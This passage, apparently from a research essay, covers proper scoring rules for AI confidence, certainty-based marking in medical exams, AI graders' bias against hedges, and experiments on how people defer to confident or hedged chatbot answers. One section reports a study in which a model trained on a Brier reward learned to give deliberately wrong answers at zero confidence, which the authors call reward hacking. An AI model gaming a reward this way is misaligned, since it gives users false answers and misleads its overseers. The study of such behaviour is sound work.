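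The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. At confidence q, the loss is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The loss for a wrong answer is 0.92 at 60% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%, while the Brier loss never exceeds 1.

### The link to answering thresholds

A tester who doesn't know the users' stakes could average the score over all possible answering thresholds instead of choosing one. This average is the Brier score in another form. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with thresholds in its prompts hardly responded to them, and then used this average as a training reward (*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*).

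For a user with threshold t, let a right answer score 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. These are the usual marks for a penalty of L = t/(1 − t), multiplied by 1 − t. Now suppose the system states a confidence q, and only users whose threshold is below q receive the answer. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average score is

- right: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2
- wrong: ∫₀^q (−t) dt = −q²/2

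Users with thresholds above q receive no answer and add 0. Both results fit the single formula

½[a − (q − a)²],

which is half of what remains when the Brier loss is subtracted from the mark for correctness. (Wu, Liu and colleagues use a scale twice as large, so the ½ disappears.) For a given answer, a is the same whatever confidence the system states, so the confidence that gives the best average score is also the one that gives the lowest Brier loss.

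A tester who uses this average therefore assumes that half of users have a threshold above 50% and one in ten has a threshold above 90%. The calculation also makes a right answer worth one point more than a wrong one to every user. If a right answer is instead worth 1 to every user and a wrong one −L, the same average comes to q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At 99% confidence, a right answer gains 0.99 and a wrong one loses about 3.6, compared with about 0.5 each in the Brier version. The difference comes from the users with the most to lose, whose penalties grow without limit as t approaches 100%.

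In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that almost any weighting of the thresholds produces a rule under which a system earns its best expected mark by reporting its confidence honestly and never gains by giving a worse answer. Percent correct is also a weighting of the thresholds, with all the weight on users whose threshold is zero. Moon traces the underlying idea, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, to work by Mark Schervish in 1989.

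### Students who had to state their confidence

Bruno de Finetti argued in 1965 that students often have partial knowledge and that a test can and should detect it. A student would give each option a probability instead of ticking one. The Brier loss for such an answer is the sum of the squared differences for all the options. On a question with five options, a student who can rule out three and splits the probability evenly between the other two loses 0.5. One who can rule out only two loses 0.67, and one who has no idea loses 0.8. An ordinary multiple-choice test would give each of these students 1 or 0, partly by luck. A year later, Shuford, Albert and Massengill showed how to generate an almost unlimited number of scoring systems in which a student gets the best expected score only by reporting honest probabilities.

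A simpler version, certainty-based marking, has had more use in medical teaching. Students answer a question and then choose one of three certainty levels. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin (2006), in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, trace its start in London to a project among several physiology departments 12 years earlier. *Using certainty-based marking*, a help page for the widely used teaching platform Moodle, gives the marks for each level and the range of certainty in which that level is the best choice.

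| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

The confidence range for each level follows from the marks. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains one point if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so it raises the expected mark when the chance of being right is above 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one point or loses four, so it raises the expected mark when that chance is above 4/5. The scheme is therefore the sum of three threshold scores, each giving one point for a right answer, with penalties of 0, 2 and 4 for a wrong one, as if the student were answering for three people with different stakes.

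*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports that University College London used the scheme in 17 formal medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. According to Gardner-Medwin's *Dissemination of confidence-based assessment*, the scores became markedly more reliable, meaning they better predicted how the same students would do on other questions. That is a good reason to record confidence, although the evidence comes from the scheme's main promoter.

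The marks can be discouraging. A student who is right 80% of the time and always chooses level 2 averages 1.2 points out of 3, which looks like 40%. Gardner-Medwin's *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* describes this as a problem with how students perceive their results. A later version starts from the percentage of right answers and adds or subtracts a bonus for well-judged certainty. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) reports a trial of this version in a voluntary revision exam with 89 students in Ljubljana. The average score was 80.4%, almost the same as the 79.8% for plain accuracy, but many students changed places in the ranking. Of those who gave feedback, 78% found the marking fair and 94% found it useful, though 40 of the 89 didn't complete both questionnaires. A common worry was that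 someone with fewer right answers could get a better grade, which the scheme does allow.

A larger trial in Nijmegen was less encouraging. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, gave 389 first-year students one practice module with certainty marks, which made no difference to their exam scores. Among the 159 who answered a survey, 43% wanted more such modules and 33% did not. The trial was a weak test of whether the method helps people learn, because only one module out of thirteen used it, and a grader of AI systems needs the marks only to measure doubt.

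### Can a system just hedge everything?

The main objection to giving credit for doubt is that a system could express doubt in every answer to earn the credit without risk. Whether this would work depends on the scoring rule.

Hedging every answer works very well if a hedge removes the penalty for an error without reducing the credit for a right answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point with or without a hedge, a confident error loses 1 and a hedged error loses nothing. System A, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, scores 20 if it is always confident and 60 if it always hedges. Cutting the credit for a hedged right answer to 0.8 helps only a little. A confident answer then has a higher expected score only if it has more than an 83% chance of being right. A hedged guess still can't lose points, so the system has no reason to abstain.

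Certainty-based marking also lets students avoid all risk by always choosing level 1, but they give up a lot of marks. Suppose a student has a 95% chance of being right on five questions and a 50% chance on five others. Choosing level 1 throughout earns 7.25 marks on average. Choosing level 3 for the five safer answers raises that average to 15.25.

The Brier score also rewards a system for distinguishing its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Imagine a system that is 90% likely to be right on half of its answers and 30% likely on the other half. If it gives 60% confidence for every answer, its average loss is 0.24. If it gives 90% for the first half and 30% for the second, the loss falls to 0.15. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, is zero in both cases.

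But a system that chooses its own answers can game the Brier score in another way. It can give a false answer, report 0% confidence in it, and incur no loss. Tan and colleagues found that training can produce this behaviour. They trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, under several rewards and measured how often its answers were right on HotpotQA-Modified, which asks questions about supplied texts after two of the texts have been removed at random, and DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

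| Reward in training | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Adding a point for correctness solved the problem as long as the Brier loss didn't outweigh it. If a model reports its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the likeliest answer and state its true probability, as Damani and colleagues had already proved. With twice the Brier loss, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with no confidence earns 0,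 so the model does better to give up on questions it would probably miss. With the logarithmic version, giving up is better below about 65%. But these incentives didn't always affect results, and on another set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier loss barely changed accuracy.

Tan and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, but it is not always bad for the user. In some cases the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is an ordinary abstention. Someone who only wants answers that are at least 50% likely to be right would prefer that to a guess that is 30% likely to be right. The behaviour harms users when the model invents a false answer instead, or gives up on questions it could have answered usefully.

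Rewarding a model for correctness minus Brier loss also improved calibration. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA-Modified with this reward. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% when trained for correctness alone, and its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large, so "80% sure" may not mean an 80% chance of being right on an unfamiliar kind of question.

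### What "very likely" means

Most chatbot answers express doubt in words, if at all. To apply a scoring rule to "probably 1987", the grader has to decide what number "probably" stands for. Moodle avoids terms such as "sure" and "very sure" in its certainty levels because they mean different things to different people.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled 115 phrases from psychology research, each with an average of 336 human ratings. "Toss-up" was rated 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They used these values to score the hedges of two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but on a set of school mathematics problems GPT-4o's hedges did worse than chance. Models often used words such as "possible" when their confidence was much higher than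 a human reader would suppose.

Longer phrases are harder to interpret than single words. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues therefore asked online workers to rate the confidence of whole sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small program to imitate the ratings. The program's scores for GPT-5-mini's answers had an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The SimpleQA figure counts abstentions as zero confidence, so it partly reflects how readily the model declines to answer. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised the AUROC to 0.81 on SimpleQA and 0.60 on NQ-Open, while asking it to give its confidence as a number produced 0.81 and 0.74. On NQ-Open, at least, the model's usual wording evidently didn't convey all the information it had about its own reliability.

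Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared how decisively 16 models worded their claims with how consistently they repeated them. They asked each question repeatedly and checked how often the new replies supported the original claim, and an AI judge rated how decisive the claim's wording was. The two largely failed to match, and a plain instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence improved the match by up to 61%. This is progress towards honest wording, but a model that repeats the same false date twenty times counts as confident under this test, so its wording could match its consistency and still mislead the user if it says "certainly".

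Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use phrases such as "perhaps" consistently, even if each model does so in its own way. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each model, they averaged the consistency of the answers containing each phrase, then used that average to predict the consistency of other answers containing it. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on average within the same set of questions and by 0.26 on a different set. Most models' phrases kept roughly the same order from task to task, but much of this came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged statements. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

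These results could mean that models don't know how sure they are, or that they know but choose the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested word choice without requiring models to judge their own certainty. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, a set of simulated predictions and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when asked again, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Supplying the key figures directly didn't fix this, so models evidently have trouble with the wording itself.

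A grader could give each model its own dictionary, using a method from Duan and colleagues that assigns each phrase a value based on how often the model's answers are right when it uses that phrase. This makes the hedges more informative to a program that has the dictionary, but the person who asked about the bridge doesn't have it and will read "probably" in the ordinary way. A mark meant to reflect what users learn should therefore use the human meanings. With either dictionary, a system that says "probably" before every answer gets the same number every time, and the Brier score shows that it hasn't separated its good answers from its bad ones.

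### How AI graders treat hedges

A grader can penalize hedges even when the rule is to ignore them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test of this with 2,000 answers that people had already marked right or wrong. The researchers added common expressions of doubt to the answers without changing the facts, and five AI models graded them against a reference. The table shows how often each model accepted right answers that GPT-4 had written.

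| AI grader | No hedge | Hedge added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Human graders' accuracy hardly changed on a sample of 100 answers, at 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. GPT-4o's drop was smaller on right answers from another system, from 88.9% to 82.3%. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", come close to a refusal, which may have confused the graders.

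The effect is large enough to distort a ranking. If a grader rejected an extra 19% of right answers because they were hedged, System A would lose about 11 percentage points by hedging every answer, even though its facts were the same. Hedges had an even larger effect when the grader chose between two replies. Llama 3 70B chose a stronger model's replies over a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% once the stronger model's replies contained hedges. A developer who trained a model on such preferences would teach it to sound sure.

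All five graders are old by the standards of late 2026, and their results differ too much to predict how a current grader would behave. Before relying on an AI grader, a tester can easily repeat the test by adding hedges to a few hundred answers with known marks and checking whether the grades change.

### Answers with many claims

A long reply can contain both firm and hedged claims. Liu, Yona and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls Barack Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". Only the year is hedged, so a single confidence rating for the whole sentence would be wrong for one of its two claims. They use an AI model to split each reply into claims and rate how confidently each one is worded.

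The claims in a reply often depend on one another. If one step of a mathematical solution is wrong, later steps may be wrong too, and replacing the doubtful step with "I don't know" leaves a solution that makes no sense. Wu, Liu and colleagues therefore kept the whole solution and highlighted the doubtful steps. They had no record of which steps were right, so they trained the model using only the final result. On a hard mathematics test, highlighting steps improved the ratio of right to wrong material by 0.183 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.806 for withholding whole answers.

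Averaging over claims also lets a system improve its score by adding easy ones. A reply with a single claim that is 60% likely to be right, stated with 60% confidence, has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If the reply adds nine obvious claims, each stated with a justified 99% confidence, the average loss falls to about 0.03, though the reader has learned nothing more about the doubtful claim. A system could also improve its average by leaving out the doubtful claim, even if it was the one the user needed.

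One remedy is to judge the text by what readers can predict after reading it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal along these lines by Band and colleagues, who count a statement of confidence as calibrated if it lets users make calibrated predictions. For the bridge, a tester could decide in advance to ask when it opened and who designed it. Readers would assign a probability to each possible answer after seeing the chatbot's reply, and the tester would score their forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Adding obvious claims to the reply wouldn't improve the score, because the tester doesn't ask about them, but leaving out the date would lower it. If the reply hedged everything equally, readers couldn't tell which parts to trust, and their forecasts would be worse.

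This approach also needs no dictionary of hedges, since each reader decides what "probably" means. It does require a comparison with readers who haven't seen the reply, because someone who already knows the bridge will forecast well whatever the chatbot writes. Human readers are also expensive. An AI model could replace them at lower cost, but if it interprets "probably" differently from people, the score will reward wording that improves the model's forecasts but misleads the user.

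## What people do with a confident answer

A reply like "probably 1987, but check" gives the reader a reason to look further. Most chatbot replies don't, so someone who can't check the facts has to judge from how the answer reads and what they already know. Several experiments have measured how well people do this. In the main ones, the AI was wrong far more often than a good chatbot normally is, which matters when judging whether participants were foolish to believe it.

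### An assistant that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at such puzzles.

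Each participant had seven puzzles to solve. Most participants also had a chat assistant beside the puzzle, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could choose whether to use it. For each puzzle, randomly assigned hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Either way, it answered confidently with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no assistant and 238 did. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. (A lower figure for wrong answers, 73.2%, pools all three experiments, including a group that earned money for being right.)

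Participants without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14. These percentages include puzzles on which people never consulted it. In the second experiment, people who used the assistant at least twice and had no time limit solved 80.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

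The assistant also made people more confident: their average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant. Participants who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The acceptance rate of 79.8% is somewhat too high as a measure of it. Many people would have reached the assistant's wrong answer alone, so some participants who "followed" it were probably agreeing with their own first thought. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the assistant changed people's answers, because the study randomised who had it and when it was wrong.

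In the third experiment, with 450 people online, participants were better at telling right advice from wrong when they were paid for right answers and given feedback. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice it asked for, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed 92.2% of the right advice, compared with 87.6%.

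The paid group still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When the assistant was wrong, the group solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% when there was no assistant. Payment and feedback always came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People who ask an AI about a drug dose or a court deadline also don't get that feedback.

Time pressure, by contrast, did not clearly change how people treated the advice. The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made people worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

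GPT-4o is an old model by now, but that matters less here than it would elsewhere because the experimenters chose its answers. The choice of puzzles is a bigger limitation. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that anyone can confirm with a little arithmetic, so a careful participant could always have caught the error. Someone who asks a factual question, such as when a bridge opened, can't work out the answer by thinking harder.

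### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

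In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with 310 new participants, using answers the model had produced earlier, all of them wrong. This time people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

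In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The third of these experiments also showed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, instead of waiting for the participant to ask.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
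|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, 812 people | none | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | ±10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, 843 people | none | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | ±10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, 853 people, AI shown automatically | none | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | ±10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI answered more questions than people without it, but got fewer right. The bad advice must therefore have led some people to give up a right answer that they knew or could have reached, as well as leading people to answer questions they would have skipped.

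Payment helped a little. Where participants could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In all three experiments, participants with money at stake also got more answers right. The effect on declining was weaker. It was too small to distinguish from chance in Study 2, where participants read the payment rule only once, and clearer in Study 3, where a reminder appeared with every question. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken payment's effect on declining, but they found no sign of this.

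The payment rule took away as much for a wrong answer as it paid for a right one (an error penalty of L = 1), so answering made sense only when the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 3, paid participants with access to AI answered 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, for an average loss of 6 cents per question. Without AI, the average loss was about half a cent. Participants would have lost nothing by declining every question, which put them in much the same position as the AI models that scored below zero when testers stated a penalty.

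Unpaid participants had more reason than paid ones to repeat the AI's suggestion, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. For them, it was as sensible as guessing on a test that marks only percent correct. But the lack of a penalty doesn't explain the change in their confidence. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. The unpaid group without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 while the share of right answers dropped to 10%. Among paid participants, average confidence rose from 37.7 without AI to 73.5 with it. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense at that level of confidence, so the main mistake was trusting the AI too much rather than choosing to answer.

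The researchers had to sort the participants' replies, as a benchmark's grader does. They counted blanks and random typing as declining, and tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers. They had planned to check their sorting with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the check because both models sorted replies unreliably.

Six questions about films are a narrow basis for conclusions about medicine or law. Little was at stake, and nobody recorded whether participants checked the answers elsewhere. The AI was also unusually bad at these questions. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, missed the hardest one but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI unreliable on purpose, because deferring to good advice is reasonable and hard to tell apart from blind trust. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying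 "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

### Length and fluency

People who can't check the facts may judge an answer by its form. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence in its answer.

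The researchers did know how confident the model was. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They could then compare the reader's confidence with the model's, and both with whether the answer was correct.

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did. Those probabilities evidently contained some information about the models' reliability that didn't reach the readers.

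In the second experiment, with 179 people, each explanation came in three lengths and opened with one of three levels of stated confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. The confidence wording also affected readers. When it matched the model's internal probability, with doubtful wording for low-probability answers and firm wording for high-probability ones, readers were better at judging the models' accuracy and picking out the wrong answers.

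Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the three models were right on only 50%, 55% and 63% of them. A reader who expects a chatbot to be right nine times in ten will overrate it on these questions but may be about right in ordinary use. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a reader can do that well whatever the share of errors.

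According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The equal ratings suggest that eloquence raised ratings about as much as errors lowered them. Users may not act on an answer they rate highly, but a developer who trains a model on users' ratings could evidently raise them by improving the prose without correcting the facts.

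Conversation may have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar studied what they call the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to assume that machines lack intuition and subjective judgement. The more conversational the chatbot was, the less participants relied on this assumption, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). Sundar suggests that a reply seems tailored because it addresses the user's question. The researchers also built a verification website and found that such tools can make users more sceptical.

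Steyvers and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and current chatbots write differently, so the size of the length effect may have changed. But an explanation can still be long, fluent and friendly whether or not its facts are right, so a reader can learn very little from these features about whether to believe it.

### When errors are rare

Following a system that is usually right is sensible, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be optimal. Their results support this more strongly than the word "surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, the assistant was right about half the time, so always copying it would have scored about 50%. Participants without it scored 45.8%, while those with it averaged about 51% over both kinds of puzzle. Access to the assistant therefore raised the average score by about five points, but confidence by nearly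 twelve.

As before, the system's value depends on whether it is more likely to be right than whatever the user would otherwise rely on, which here was their own reasoning. The paid group in the third experiment reasoned better, solving 64.2% of the puzzles without the assistant. They averaged 63.3% with its advice, so it brought them no overall gain.

The next table estimates how much harm the same behaviour would do if errors were less common. It applies the acceptance rates from the first experiment, 92.7% for right answers and 79.8% for wrong ones, to 10,000 answers that people have asked for. The 7% and 24% rows roughly match the error rates of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 on the AA-Omniscience questions they answered. The last column is based on the assumptions that people who reject a right answer end up wrong, and that people who reject a wrong one find the right answer 73.5%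 of the time, the rate in the three experiments combined.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Right, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, followed | Wrong, rejected | User right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,085 | 715 | 160 | 40 | 91.1% |
| 7% | 8,621 | 679 | 559 | 141 | 87.3% |
| 24% | 7,045 | 555 | 1,915 | 485 | 74.0% |
| 50% | 4,635 | 365 | 3,990 | 1,010 | 53.8% |

With the same habits, people act on 160 false answers out of 10,000 answers when 2% are wrong, and on 3,990 when 50% are wrong. The false share of the answers they act on rises from 1.7% to 46%.

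At the lower error rate, rejecting answers does more harm than accepting them, because people reject about 18 right answers for every wrong one. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 98% of the time, compared with 91.1% for someone who used their own judgement as these participants did. If e is the share of wrong answers, rejecting loses 0.073 × (1 − e) right answers and gains 0.202 × 0.735 × e. On these puzzles, the gain exceeds the loss only when the system is wrong more than about 33% of the time.

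That is a strong argument for deference, but it depends on people having only their own reasoning to fall back on when they reject an answer. If they look it up in a reliable source instead, rejecting a right answer loses them only the time it takes to check. With 2% of answers wrong, a user with this level of suspicion would make about 19 checks for each error found, while someone who checked answers at random would need 50. Nineteen checks are too many for film trivia but may be well worth the trouble for a child's medicine.

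The stakes matter in the same way for people who don't check. When 2% of answers are wrong, acting on the answers people follow is better than having no answer as long as an error does less than about 57 times as much harm as a right answer does good. When half are wrong, the limit is about 1.2 times. The parent with a pharmacist on the phone had a penalty of 99, so that parent should ask the pharmacist even if the system is right 98% of the time.

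The acceptance rates might change as errors became rarer. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research on automated aids in which people scrutinised the aid less as their trust in it grew. A user who has seen hundreds of right answers may accept nearly all the wrong ones too. With 2% of answers wrong, this would matter little, since even complete trust would let through only 200 errors in 10,000 answers instead of 160. Complete trust would also keep the 715 right answers that the more suspicious user rejects. Participants in the experiments may have brought some of this trust from everyday use. If so, they were following a habit that was reasonable there but didn't suit the conditions the experimenters had created.

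A 2% error rate is an average over questions that vary widely in difficulty. Suppose 9,600 of the 10,000 questions are routine and the system gets them all right, while the other 400 are obscure and it gets half of them wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. A user who accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rates on both kinds of question will act on 345 of the obscure answers, and 46% of those will be false, as in the experiments. The user does best to accept every routine answer but would do better to look further on the obscure questions. If the system answers both kinds in the same confident tone, only someone who already knows which questions are obscure can treat them differently.

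## How people respond to expressed doubt and withheld answers

If a system hedges or withholds its doubtful answers, users have a reason to treat some answers differently from others. Marking schemes can reward both hedging and withholding, but users benefit only if they check or reject the doubtful answers and still act on the good ones.

### Doubt in words

How often people rely on an answer depends partly on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper, found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The rate was 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's", even though that means much the same as "I'm pretty sure it's".

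A hedge can reduce reliance almost to nothing, but that helps only when the answer is wrong. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined how hedges affect users. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that first-person doubt made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and that impersonal wording such as "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Later papers report different results on whether people also got more answers right. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy improved, while *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that it did not. The difference matters because a hedge that lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally makes users more cautious but no better at telling which answers are right.

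Poelitz and colleagues measured the two separately, using a puzzle that a person and an AI system solve together. The person sees the target pattern and describes the next piece, for example "the pink spiral piece". The system sees 24 pieces, some very similar, then places one and reports back. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about 36% of which were right. Participants said whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions.

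| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | How confident the system seemed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% | 85.5 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges placed using knowledge of the errors | 36.4% | 73.7% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% | 56.6 |
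| Original message, with a view of the board | 30.1% | 64.8% | 83.3 |

With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. A precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones, although it expressed no doubt. It let people compare the piece they had asked for with the piece the system had chosen.

In the third version, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to about half of them, never to a right one. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 21 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). These participants judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. But no real system could hedge this way, because it would have to identify its own errors.

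The fourth version is closer to what a developer could build. It showed a hedge whenever the model spread its probability widely over the possible pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% error rate across all moves. People who saw a hedge on the 13 right moves accepted them 49% of the time, compared with 87% for people who saw only the description.

Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18.5 percentage points and of wrong moves by 6.9, though neither difference was statistically significant. If both differences are real, the hedges led people to reject about 7 more right moves and about 4 more wrong ones per hundred moves. If a rejected move counts as 0, the hedges are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong move does more than 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Badly placed hedges do more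 harm as a system improves. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, the hedges would lead them to reject about 17 more right moves per hundred and fewer than one more wrong one.

The model's stated beliefs about the moves in the puzzle study had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance and well below the usual values for factual questions. Better signals can help, as they did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on wording. The puzzle study is good evidence against badly placed hedges, but it doesn't show that hedges based on a model's own uncertainty must fail. It also recorded only what people said they would do in someone else's game, and they might act differently in their own.

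### Marks on words, relations and whole answers

Some interfaces show doubt beside or on top of an answer instead of in its sentences. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways to do this. They gave eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini, to 192 people in the United States who did not have medical jobs. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks. A second saw an uncertainty bar for the whole answer, and a third saw individual words shaded by the model's uncertainty about them. The fourth saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. Everyone could open the links in an answer or search the web.

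Shading single words was meant to encourage caution, but it raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People in every group agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and the shading didn't significantly widen that gap.

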